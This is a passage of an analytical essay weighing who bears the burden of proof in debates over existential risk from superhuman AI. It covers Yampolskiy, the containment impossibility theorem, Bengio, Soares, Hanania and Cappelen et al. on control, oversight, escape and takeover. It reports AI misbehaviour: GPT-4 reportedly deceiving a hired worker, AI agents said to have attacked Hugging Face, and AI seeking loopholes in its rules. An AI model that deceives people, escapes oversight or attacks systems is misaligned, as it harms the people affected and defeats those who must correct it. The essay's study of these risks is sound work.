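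LeCun's claim about malicious users is less convincing. He pointed out that social networks already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech, and that there are more good people than bad ones. But he accepted that the attacker sometimes has the advantage. More powerful AI in the hands of good people protects everyone else only if they can control it, which is the point in dispute.

"We're just not going to build it" works only if people notice the danger in time and everyone who could build the system then refrains. Both were easy for nuclear cars, because people already knew that radiation was dangerous and no country would be at a military disadvantage without such cars. LeCun's other example, Project Orion, was a plan to propel a spacecraft with nuclear explosions. It conflicted with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space, so restraint in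 this case depended on governments agreeing to a rule. The same governments built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, knowing they were extremely dangerous, because each feared falling behind the others.

Firt adds that people have always wanted to build things safely and have often failed, citing Chernobyl, sunken submarines and contaminated baby formula. Those failures show that a sincere intention to build safely is not enough, though they don't show that AI will cause a catastrophe. Builders may also discover the danger only after they have finished. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest models they had already built.

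### Mitchell's case that the danger is speculative

LeCun tried to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely even if somebody builds a superhuman AI. Mitchell mainly disputed that anyone will build one in the foreseeable future. She told Griffiths that AI systems have no desires or agency of their own and learn passively from language, without the experience people gain from having bodies and acting in the world. In the debate she recalled that people in the 1950s and 1960s had also wrongly predicted superintelligent machines. She called the fear of extinction unfounded speculation and asked for scientific evidence.

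Mitchell's best example was a New York Times report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. She looked into it and found that GPT-4 had no access to the web. A person had suggested hiring a worker and had typed everything in. Her finding is a good reason to check alarming anecdotes before treating them as evidence, but by 2026 it was a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without a person typing in each step.

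The failed predictions of the 1950s are a reason to distrust confident forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive. But Tegmark pointed out that experts had also underestimated progress, since three years before the debate most AI researchers thought machines were decades away from mastering language. Neither mistake provides much evidence about how a superhuman system would behave.

Mitchell's argument about behavior is that it is a fallacy to imagine a machine smarter than people in every respect but without the common sense to understand what they want. If asked to fix climate change, such a machine would know that people didn't want it to kill everyone. She is probably right about that, but as a commenter on von Wendt's post replied, the AI could understand our goals and not care about them. A con artist may understand exactly what his victims want and still cheat them.

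She also argued that society is resilient because its institutions and technologies provide many layers of protection against sudden shocks. This is true of many past shocks, and it makes her confidence more reasonable than it would be if one failure could bring everything down. But an intelligent opponent, unlike an earthquake, would look for a way around the defenses.

Tim Scarfe and David Foster largely agreed with Mitchell. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI*, a commentary on the event, they complain that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism by which AI would lead to extinction. He had described three routes to disaster: an AI with the wrong goals, a malicious user, and humans gradually losing out to machines that do everything better. Scarfe and Foster have a point, since each route is possible but none comes with a probability. LeCun's account of gradual engineering also lacks one.

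In her opening statement, Mitchell compared severe restrictions on AI with halting vaccines because of unfounded speculation about their risks. Both could deprive people of large benefits. But speculation about the dangers of an approved vaccine is unfounded because regulators required the manufacturer to test it on thousands of volunteers before approving it. The comparison therefore supports Tegmark's demand that AI developers provide evidence of safety first.

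### LeCun's bet against language models

LeCun's optimism also depended on a forecast about technology. He called autoregressive language models, which generate text one piece at a time, intrinsically unsafe. He told Griffiths that they would still be unsafe if making them larger produced human-level intelligence, but he didn't expect that to happen. He bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems that could reason and plan.

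The five years end in June 2028, so LeCun has not yet lost the bet. But the leading AI companies have taught language models to reason, and these models are still their main product. Meta itself turned toward more powerful language models, and LeCun confirmed on November 18, 2025, that he was leaving, as Fortune (2025) reported. His new company, AMI Labs, works on world models and has raised more than $1 billion.

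LeCun's view of language models has changed little. At a lecture in April 2026, he said that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on them reaching human-level intelligence, and called that idea "complete BS", according to Brown University (2026). In French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs*, he accepts that they are useful products but still thinks they won't lead to human-level intelligence, because they can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face.

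LeCun says a human-level language model would be intrinsically unsafe, so if he is wrong about the limits of language models, his own argument gives reason to expect danger. Other developers may disagree that such a model would be unsafe, or believe they can fix the problem. But "we" can refuse to build an unsafe system only if the builders agree on which systems are unsafe. LeCun predicted that they would abandon this design, but so far they have greatly increased their spending on it, including at Meta, where he was chief AI scientist.

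## Yampolskiy's demand for proof that superhuman AI can be controlled

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asks for far more than the unbuilt design LeCun offered. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that people can control a superhuman AI. Ideally he wants a constructive proof, which would show how to build the controls as well as that they could exist. After a long survey of the literature, he reports that nobody has such a proof, or even an idea for a prototype that might work.

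*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) takes computer science as its model, because researchers there normally check that a problem has a solution before they spend money looking for one. The danger of failure is a better reason to ask for proof first than the customs of computer science, since engineers often proceed without proof. Nobody had proved on paper that a powered aircraft could carry a person when the Wright brothers proved it by flying one. But a failed flight endangered only the pilot, whereas a failed attempt to control a superhuman AI could endanger everyone.

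Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that developers, too, have a burden of proof. They must show that their AI will be safe regardless of its abilities, what it learns, and where or how long people use it. He compares this to showing that a pit bull is safe to everyone, and admits that it is a very high standard. In *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's announcement of a 2024 book, he concludes that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it.

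The condition about time is the most reasonable of these. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of escaping control in any one year. Over a century the chance is about 10%, and over a thousand years it is about 63%. Yampolskiy and Tam Hunt similarly argue in Nautilus that people must consider the risk in every future decade, not only the next one or two. The percentages above assume that the annual risk never falls, but people who had controlled a system for a century would probably have become better at it.

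### The limits of verification

Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify some AI. A program that plays tic-tac-toe meets only a few thousand positions, so a person can check its move in each. A superhuman AI would face situations nobody had listed in advance. Yampolskiy also chooses the hardest case, a superhuman AI that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could control anything simpler. He is right about that, but failing to control such an AI would not show that one unable to rewrite itself is also uncontrollable.

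Even if developers had a proof, somebody would have to check it, and checkers make mistakes. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. A second person or program can check the first, but then somebody has to check the second, and so on without end. He concludes that more checking can keep raising the probability that a proof is correct, but never to certainty.

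That probability can get very high. If each check misses an error 10% of the time and the checks are independent, three checks will all miss it one time in a thousand, and six will all miss it one time in a million. Real checks are rarely independent, since people who share a mistaken assumption will overlook the same error. But people already fly on airliners whose software has the same problem.

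Yampolskiy and Hunt answer that probabilistic confidence is not acceptable when the stakes are this high. No developer could meet that burden, because Yampolskiy demands a proof, says that every proof is only probably correct, and rejects anything that is only probably correct. The test therefore amounts to a ban and needs the same justification as one.

Yampolskiy also argues that nobody can predict a superhuman AI. Anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the AI is smarter than any person. At most, this rules out exact predictions, which control doesn't always require. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but anybody can predict that it will beat them and that it will never move a pawn backwards. The prediction about pawns depends on the rules of chess,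 though, and an AI acting in the world has no such rules limiting what it can do.

Part of Yampolskiy's case depends on what counts as control. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. The car might brake in the middle of the highway, pull over onto the shoulder, or drive on to a rest stop because it guesses what the passenger needs. It might also ignore orders and stop at the gym because exercise would do the passenger good. In his view, none of these options provides both safety and control, because people give bad orders and a car that decides for itself is in charge. But a car that pulls over on request, and that its passenger can always redirect, is under control in the ordinary sense, even though a malicious passenger could misuse it.

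Yampolskiy moves from the lack of a proof that control is possible to the much stronger claim that no safe design exists, and says that only a mathematical proof could definitively show him to be wrong. This claim needs support too, and he fairly quotes people who doubt it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, once warned that calling safe AI impossible is a statement about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence that it is hard, unless they produce a proof of impossibility.

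In reply, Yampolskiy collects impossibility results from many fields. One is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no way of combining voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Many elections work tolerably well despite this. In *I'm an AI expert*, a 2023 opinion piece for The Hill, he insists that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake. That is hard to reconcile with the end of his survey, where he says that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts.

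### A program that detects every harmful program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016, published in a journal in 2021), is the best-known attempt to prove such an impossibility mathematically. It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can always tell whether a given program will eventually halt or run forever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that applies the predictor to itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted. The program would halt if the prediction was "runs forever" and run forever if the prediction was "halts", so the predictor would be wrong either way.

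Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve Turing's problem, and so can't exist either. Their argument has six steps:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could take any program and its input and always work out correctly, in a finite time, whether running it would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. You don't need to know whether T halts on I.
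3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, isolated from the outside world. If T finishes, the new program then does something that harms people.
4. T can't hurt anyone in isolation. The new program therefore harms people if T halts, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Run Harm on the new program. If the answer is "harmful", T halts. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

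For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. Correctly deciding whether the new program is dangerous would then settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and has at least one way of harming people. They conclude that no algorithm can decide when to stop it. In the abstract of the 2021 version, they say that "total containment" is impossible in principle. The Max Planck Society gave the public a much broader message in its press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

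### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a detector that works for every program. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) point this out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, and trace the core of the argument to a 1953 result by Henry Gordon Rice. Rice showed that no general procedure can decide whether a program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. People can still answer the question for particular programs, such as seeing that a program that prints "hello" and then stops will halt, even though halting can't be detected in general.

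Determined effort can sometimes settle whether a particular program halts even where no general method exists, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible before it halts, and no general method can identify one. When they wrote their paper, nobody had been able to prove whether about 40 programs with only five internal states halted. An online collaboration settled the last of these cases in 2024, and a computer proof checker confirmed the result. But this came 35 years after the record holder was found in 1989, and these programs are far simpler than any chatbot.

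The theorem also assumes a detector that always gives the right answer. A checker could instead approve a program only when it finds a proof of safety. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would not approve a dangerous one, provided its definition of safety was correct. Engineers already use formal methods of this kind for tasks such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues object that these methods work only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superhuman AI would take in the state of the whole world. This is a serious practical difficulty, but their theorem does not prove that nobody can overcome it.

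Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI from parts already proved safe. In one of their designs, a second program, the judge, checks every output and replaces any bad one with a harmless one. If the AI always halts and the judge is always right, no bad output gets through. They admit that somebody would first have to write the judge, which means expressing human values as a formula. The guarantee can also fail when an AI works in a loop, as agents do, because the judge checks each output separately and not the combined effect of a long series. Testing every possible input in advance is infeasible, since even 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, have more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

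A newer argument, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), concerns AI that rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita grants that someone may verify a fixed system at one moment, but he proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next changes itself. He concludes that a system can be certified permanently only if its behavior has stopped evolving. This result is more relevant to Yampolskiy's fears than the original theorem, but it too rules out only a method that works for every system. Developers could try to build an AI that accepts a change to itself only if the change comes with a proof of safety. Such restrictions do sacrifice generality, as Gumbau Mezquita says, but the theorem doesn't determine how much useful ability the AI would lose.

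The theorem's most important limitation is that it applies equally to simple software. No program can decide, for every possible phone app, whether it would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, and that nothing has happened. They doubt that a superintelligent machine would be equally safe in practice, and they may well be right. But the reason to fear it would then be what it could do and what it might aim at, rather than a theorem that also covers phone apps.

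Yampolskiy acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof covers only arbitrary programs, and that in theory developers could design a particular AI to be safe. He doubts that they will. He notes that a leading AI conference draws about 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100. Even if each safety researcher is worth ten others, he estimates, they have only about a 9% chance of building the first AI with general intelligence, leaving a 91% chance that it will be an arbitrary one. This estimate bases the odds on the number of researchers, but a few companies lead the field, and they employ safety researchers. A carelessly built AI is also not arbitrary in the theorem's sense. Still, developers train today's leading models instead of assembling them from proven parts, and the possibility of verifying a suitably designed AI offers little reassurance if nobody is designing one.

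### Three standards of evidence

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio asks for "very strong evidence", which is less than proof, before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. His reasons are that the stakes include human extinction and that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI behave as its developers intend. He expects written instructions to have loopholes, as laws and contracts do. An AI that can easily reach its goal within the rules will cause no trouble. If the two conflict, it may look for a loophole, as a company's lawyers do, and a superhuman AI would be better at finding one than they are.

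This standard applies to the conclusion that nobody needs to worry, so failing to meet it is a reason to study and prepare for the risk, but not necessarily to stop all work on AI. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, would also limit access to superhuman systems unless they are demonstrably safe.

The FAQ contains a poll that lets skeptics show where their confidence comes from. Bengio asks for the probability that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. He then asks how likely it is, if that happens, that someone would order such an AI to do something catastrophic, how likely it is that someone would make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and how likely existing defenses would be to protect us. If a skeptic answers 50% to each of the first three questions, Bengio's formula gives a 37.5% chance (0.5 × 0.75) that our safety will depend on the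 defenses. To get the risk of catastrophe down to one in a million, the skeptic needs defenses that fail less than three times in a million. A skeptic who thinks nobody will build a superhuman AI in that time can rely on much weaker defenses, but needs strong evidence for that forecast.

Critics compare this kind of caution to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief risks an infinite loss, however unlikely that loss is. By that reasoning, anyone could demand strong evidence against even an implausible disaster by making it big enough. Bengio replies that the probabilities here are not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. He admits that such figures are subjective and wouldn't base policy on them alone. They are weak evidence of danger, but they give a reason to take AI more seriously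 than an invented disaster.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, reject the demand for proof in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because the world may not match its assumptions. For example, an engineer might prove from a circuit diagram that no program can alter a protected memory cell. But attackers discovered that rapidly rewriting the cells on either side can cause an electrical disturbance that changes the protected cell. Yudkowsky and Soares approve of taking justified risks, but they compare AI to a car heading for a cliff rather than one that should pull over because its seatbelts are faulty.

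A skeptic can fairly refuse to prove that superhuman AI can be controlled. Yampolskiy himself says nobody can provide certainty about any software, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear AI as much as he does, don't ask for it. But the skeptic still has to provide some evidence.

A skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe near zero is making a confident claim, so Bengio's standard is much harder for them to refuse. They can reasonably ask how strong the evidence must be, since Bengio gives no figure. A skeptic who says only that the case for danger is too weak to act on can accept the standard and still object to the precautions Bengio wants.

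Yudkowsky and Soares also have a burden of proof, because they claim that if developers build a vastly superhuman AI with today's knowledge, everyone will predictably die. Their main reason is that developers grow an AI instead of designing it, and so give it drives only loosely related to what they intended. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this sort of thing "goes wrong by default". That is a prediction about what will happen unless somebody prevents it, not a position that stands until somebody refutes it, so a skeptic can fairly demand evidence for it. The comparison with the car has the same weakness, because the skeptic doesn't accept that there is a cliff.

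Yudkowsky does not claim that safe AI is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of solving it. Better research could therefore make Yudkowsky less pessimistic, whereas Yampolskiy predicts that every future safety mechanism will eventually fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the symmetry objection if their reasons are good, just as someone who can show that a car is heading for a cliff doesn't have to add that nobody has proved the road safe. If their reasons are bad, the objection doesn't support their conclusion, because it shows only that nobody knows, and they claim to know. They need it only against a skeptic who dismisses their reasons without examining them, on the grounds that nobody has ever seen a superhuman AI kill anyone.

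## Hanania, Thorstad and their critics: which side makes the less likely claim?

A skeptic can answer the symmetry objection by denying that the two claims started out equally likely. If one person says a house is haunted and another says it isn't, most people would expect the first to produce evidence, even if neither has any. The skeptic puts the claim that superhuman AI will cause a catastrophe in the same category as the claim about the ghost. It requires many things to be true at once, and no such catastrophe has happened before, so the skeptic gives it a low prior. Evidence that fits both hypotheses equally well gives nobody, including the skeptic, a reason to change their prior.

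A low prior for one side's claim is a better reason for an unequal burden of proof than any convention about who has to argue first, but only if that low prior is justified.

### Ten weak objections

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the political commentator Richard Hanania supports a low prior on doom with a short calculation. He had always found the arguments for doom somewhat compelling but suspected they were wrong. His explanation is that a prediction of doom holds only if every objection to it fails, so a skeptic needs just one to succeed. Suppose there are ten independent objections, each with a 20% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are false is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the worriers have about an 89% chance of being wrong, even though each objection is weak.

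Hanania then lists eight objections of his own, with probabilities he says he "just made up". He gives 35% to AI research stagnating indefinitely, and 35% to people being mistaken about what intelligence is, because abilities are specific to particular domains. He gives 30% to alignment being easy, 25% to extra intelligence bringing little advantage, and 25% to AI seeking power only if somebody programs it to. He gives 10% each to AI being benevolent, AI finding people worth keeping around, and rival AIs holding each other in check. The chance that all eight are false is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 12%.

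He also allows a 40% chance that nobody can do anything about the danger and a 40% chance that politics would prevent a solution. His probability that the danger is real and people can do something about it is therefore 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 4%. He still puts the danger itself at 12%, although he expects that arguments he hasn't thought of would lower that figure. He considers 4% high enough that some people should work on the problem, so he disagrees mainly with those who think doom is likely or obvious.

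Hanania acknowledges that his objection about power-seeking may just be part of his objection that alignment is easy, and that his two objections about intelligence are similar. Counting each pair once, at the higher of its two probabilities, raises the chance that the worriers are right from 12% to 22%. He replies that there are more ways to divide arguments than to combine them, and that listing every way of solving alignment would make the case for doom look weaker.

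It would, but only if the list changed his mind about how easy alignment is. Someone who thinks alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, and then names three independent ways it could be easy, has to give each about 11% to keep the total at 30%. If they give each a modest-sounding 20%, the total rises to 49%, even though they have learned nothing new about alignment.

An objection can also be true without preventing a catastrophe. Even if intelligence is only a collection of separate skills, an AI could be dangerous because it is very good at hacking, persuasion and biology. If each of the ten objections, when true, would prevent a catastrophe only half the time, the worriers' chance of being right rises from 11% to 35%.

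The independence assumption matters even more. If all ten objections were true or false together, the chance that at least one was true would be only 20%, and the worriers would have an 80% chance of being right. For a more realistic case, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is a forgiving technology, in which case each objection has a 35% chance of being true, and a 50% chance that it is unforgiving, in which case each has a 5% chance. Each objection still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that all ten fail is about 31%, nearly three times Hanania's figure, because they tend to fail together if AI is unforgiving.

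One of Hanania's readers made the reverse argument, that AI could kill everyone in several ways and only one of them has to happen. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 20% chance, the probability of doom would be 89%.

### The same calculation in reverse

Nate Soares makes a more careful version of this reversal in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, and "disjunctive" means that any one of several failures is enough for ruin.) He is answering people who kept asking how he could be so sure that humanity would hit the narrow target of catastrophe, and he argues that survival is the narrow target. For humanity to survive, he says, there must be a workable plan for using AI to prevent disaster, and a leading developer must know about it, accept it and have enough time to carry it out. Researchers must also notice every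 lethal problem before it kills anyone, managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and nobody must leak the technology to a more careless group. Soares puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

He gives no probabilities for the items on his list. But if survival needed ten independent things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the probability of survival would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. In Hanania's example, the same product is the probability of doom. Anyone who accepted both calculations would give survival and doom about an 11% chance each, although the two should add up to 100%.

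Soares had already explained how this happens in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had divided the argument for catastrophe into steps, estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. Soares objected that people like to look reasonably uncertain about each step, so they give each a probability near 50%. Three such steps multiply to 12.5%, and six to about 1.6%, whatever the subject. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy. When he tried the method himself, he got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, though the number of steps shouldn't change his answer.

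To show how the opposite argument would feel, he wrote one in which humanity's survival requires three things: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are good at it. Someone trying to be moderate might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen. If somebody predicts that next New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery, it makes sense to multiply the probabilities. He thinks the argument for catastrophe has at least two steps, since somebody has to build the AI and everyone then has to die as a result. Soares's argument for survival works only if humanity needs all three conditions, and people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. If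 they certainly survive when all three hold and have a 30% chance otherwise, the probability of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, which is about twice as high as before.

The longer list from 2022 has the same problem. Soares concedes that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination, and that the items are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the items' probabilities. Such correlation raises the probability of any claim that requires several things to be true, whichever side makes it. If survival depends on meeting ten independent requirements, each with a probability of 80%, the chance of survival is 11%. If there is instead a 50% chance that humanity is competent and meets each requirement with a probability of 95%, and a 50% chance that it is incompetent and meets each with a probability of 65%, the average is still 80%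 but the chance of survival rises to 31%.

Soares stays above 90% because he is fairly sure that humanity is incompetent. He cites the American response to COVID, when the federal government banned private testing early on. A skeptic could point to the vaccines, which companies developed in less than a year. The two sides can use evidence to argue about humanity's competence, which is better than arguing about the length of a list.

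A commenter called titotal noticed that Soares, on the other side, takes it almost for granted that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If its chance were only 50%, a 90% probability of ruin would fall to 45%. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is not very good. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which overtook some 2,500 years of human thought about Go after roughly three days of playing against itself. He called this a strong hint rather than a proof. The hint is weaker than he suggests, because nobody can practice defeating humanity the way a Go program practices, by playing millions of games under fixed rules.

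Which side seems to be making the bold claim depends partly on which outcome is given a number. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that Carlsmith's 5% chance of disaster meant being 95% confident of no disaster, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence". But the two figures express the same belief, so the same evidence would justify both.

### Four ways to survive

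In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deliberately ask for an account of how humanity survives AI, because they think an account of how AI destroys humanity always sounds speculative. They say openly that this framing puts the burden of proof on people skeptical of the risk.

Their argument for doom has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they also mean reducing the population drastically for thousands of years, or leaving people unable to make meaningful choices. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe two ways for each to fail:

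- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect it and disable it.

They raise difficulties for each. Progress and investment so far count against a technical plateau, and even without superintelligence, millions of AIs with roughly human ability could become dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and the weapons. A ban needs nearly every country to give up something it wants. They think an accident might persuade people to agree on one, as the Three Mile Island accident turned Americans against new nuclear plants, but no ban of this kind has lasted a thousand years. Alignment requires only that AI be indifferent enough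 to leave us alone, but even an indifferent AI might compete with us for scarce resources or resist our attempts to control it. Oversight has to work for thousands of years, while developers keep using each gain in safety as a reason to build something more powerful.

To estimate the probability of doom, Cappelen and colleagues compare the stories to four coins. Humanity tosses the second coin only if the first comes up tails, and so on, and dies out if all four come up tails. The chance of each story is conditional on the earlier ones having failed. They work out the result for several imaginary readers:

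| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Philosophers who worry about AI calculate as Hanania does, treating one success as enough for survival, whereas Soares lists many requirements. Hanania's eight objections fit into the philosophers' categories. Stagnating research, the low value of extra intelligence and the mistake about what intelligence is fall under a technical plateau, with a combined probability of 68%. Easy alignment, the lack of a drive for power, benevolence and a willingness to keep us around fall under alignment, at 57%. Rival AIs that check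 each other fall under oversight, at 10%. He doesn't mention a ban. The chance that everything fails is 0.32 × 0.43 × 0.9, or about 12%, which matches Hanania's own figure.

Hanania thinks a figure like this shows that the worriers are probably wrong. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "at least 5%". These conclusions are compatible, because an outcome with a 12% chance probably won't happen, but that chance is still far too high to ignore.

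They improve on his method by using conditional probabilities, which solve the independence problem if people estimate them honestly, though that is difficult. Someone who would give each story 50% on its own has to consider what they would learn from the failure of the earlier ones. If countries have failed to ban dangerous AI because they are racing each other, they may also cut corners on oversight. If the four stories have conditional chances of 50%, 45%, 35% and 25%, the probability of doom is about 13%, roughly twice the moderate optimist's.

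The table also helps the skeptic in one respect, because 90% confidence in each story is enough to bring the risk down to one in ten thousand. But the skeptic must remain 90% confident in oversight even after supposing that science found no barrier, countries failed to agree on a ban, and the AI turned out to have dangerous goals, and few people have an argument for that. Anyone who relies on fewer stories needs more confidence in them. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% needs a 75% chance of alignment or oversight working to keep the risk at 5%, and a 99.5% chance to bring it down to 0.1%.

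Asking for survival stories is not entirely neutral, because the calculation treats humanity's destruction as certain if all four fail. A commentary called *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) praises the paper for reversing the usual order and starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy us. This may be useful, but the assumption still needs support, since an AI could try to destroy humanity and fail. Cappelen and colleagues say readers can add a category for other ways to survive. If that category had a 50% chance of saving humanity once the four had failed, every figure in the last column would halve.

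Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that Cappelen and colleagues never establish that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. They replied in the same journal by defending three of their challenges, including the claim that AIs will form goals that conflict with ours. Both sides were then arguing about how AI systems come to have goals, and their arguments no longer depended on who had the burden of proof.

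People can also reasonably expect to survive even if they don't know how. In 1950 nobody could have explained how the world would avoid a nuclear war for the next 75 years, and there would have been good reason to doubt any detailed story. People who worry about superhuman AI usually say that they can't predict exactly how it would defeat us, and that they don't have to. They should accept that skeptics don't have to predict exactly how we would survive. But both sides have to explain why the outcome they expect is likely.

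### Thorstad's case for a very low prior

The philosopher David Thorstad defends the unequal burden of proof without multiplying the probabilities of a list of objections. His *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) is mainly about longtermism, the view that we should often give priority to our effects on the distant future, but it also covers the claim that AI poses a significant existential risk in the near term. He thinks such claims are implausible before we look at the evidence, and that their defenders haven't offered enough evidence to change that. If he is right on both counts, we should give these claims a very low probability at the start and keep it very low.

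Thorstad complains that defenders often skip both points and reply that the claim surely deserves a probability of at least 1%, which is enough when the stakes are this high. He calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". Anyone can argue this way, as critics of Pascal's wager showed by imagining a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's own example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would readily give it a probability below 10^-100.

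He argues more generally that most strong claims about the distant future must have low probabilities, because they rule each other out. At most a hundred incompatible claims can have a probability of 1% each, and people can invent far more than that, so being possible isn't enough to give a claim a probability of 1%.

This is correct, and it is enough to reject the carol story, which is improbable because each of its many details rules out most of the alternatives. It is a weaker objection to the claim that something will go badly wrong with superhuman AI, because that claim is much broader. It covers any superhuman system with any harmful goal, using any method, in any year.

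Even so, "superhuman AI will cause a catastrophe this century" does require more than its denial. Somebody has to build the system, it has to escape control, and people have to fail to stop it in time. The denial is true if any of these doesn't happen, which gives the skeptic a real advantage. But that advantage shrinks once we suppose that somebody has built such systems, the situation the symmetry objection concerns. A skeptic then has to claim that people will keep control of all of them, or that the ones they lose will do no great harm. That is at least as demanding as claiming that one will escape and cause a catastrophe. A skeptic who relies on the low prior should therefore say whether it comes from doubt that anyone will build superhuman AI or from confidence that people could control it. By December 2026, with AI proving famous conjectures, the doubt was harder to defend than when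 Hanania put the chance of indefinite stagnation at 35%.

Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that are supposed to show that agents with many different goals would seek power. One target is a model by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. If the challenges succeed, the worriers lose one of their arguments. That wouldn't prove that AI won't seek power, and its effect on the probability that AI would do so depends on how much anyone had relied on those theorems.

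### Chappell's reply

Thorstad's main example of the gambit came from another philosopher, Richard Yetter Chappell. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes gives a high expected value (the stakes multiplied by their probability). He was criticizing *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022). The "time of perils" is the idea that humanity faces unusual danger now but will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. Thorstad called this idea probably false and concluded that reducing existential risk may not be overwhelmingly important.

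In a comment under Thorstad's post, Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He was explaining that "probably false" is not a low enough probability for Thorstad's conclusion, since a claim with a 40% chance of being true is also probably false. He wasn't trying to prove that the probability was 1%. He also denied that the carols were remotely as credible as the time of perils. Another commenter thought Thorstad understood expected value well, and that he and Chappell disagreed about whether the probability was tiny. This commenter would probably side with Chappell if "very low" meant below one in 10,000.

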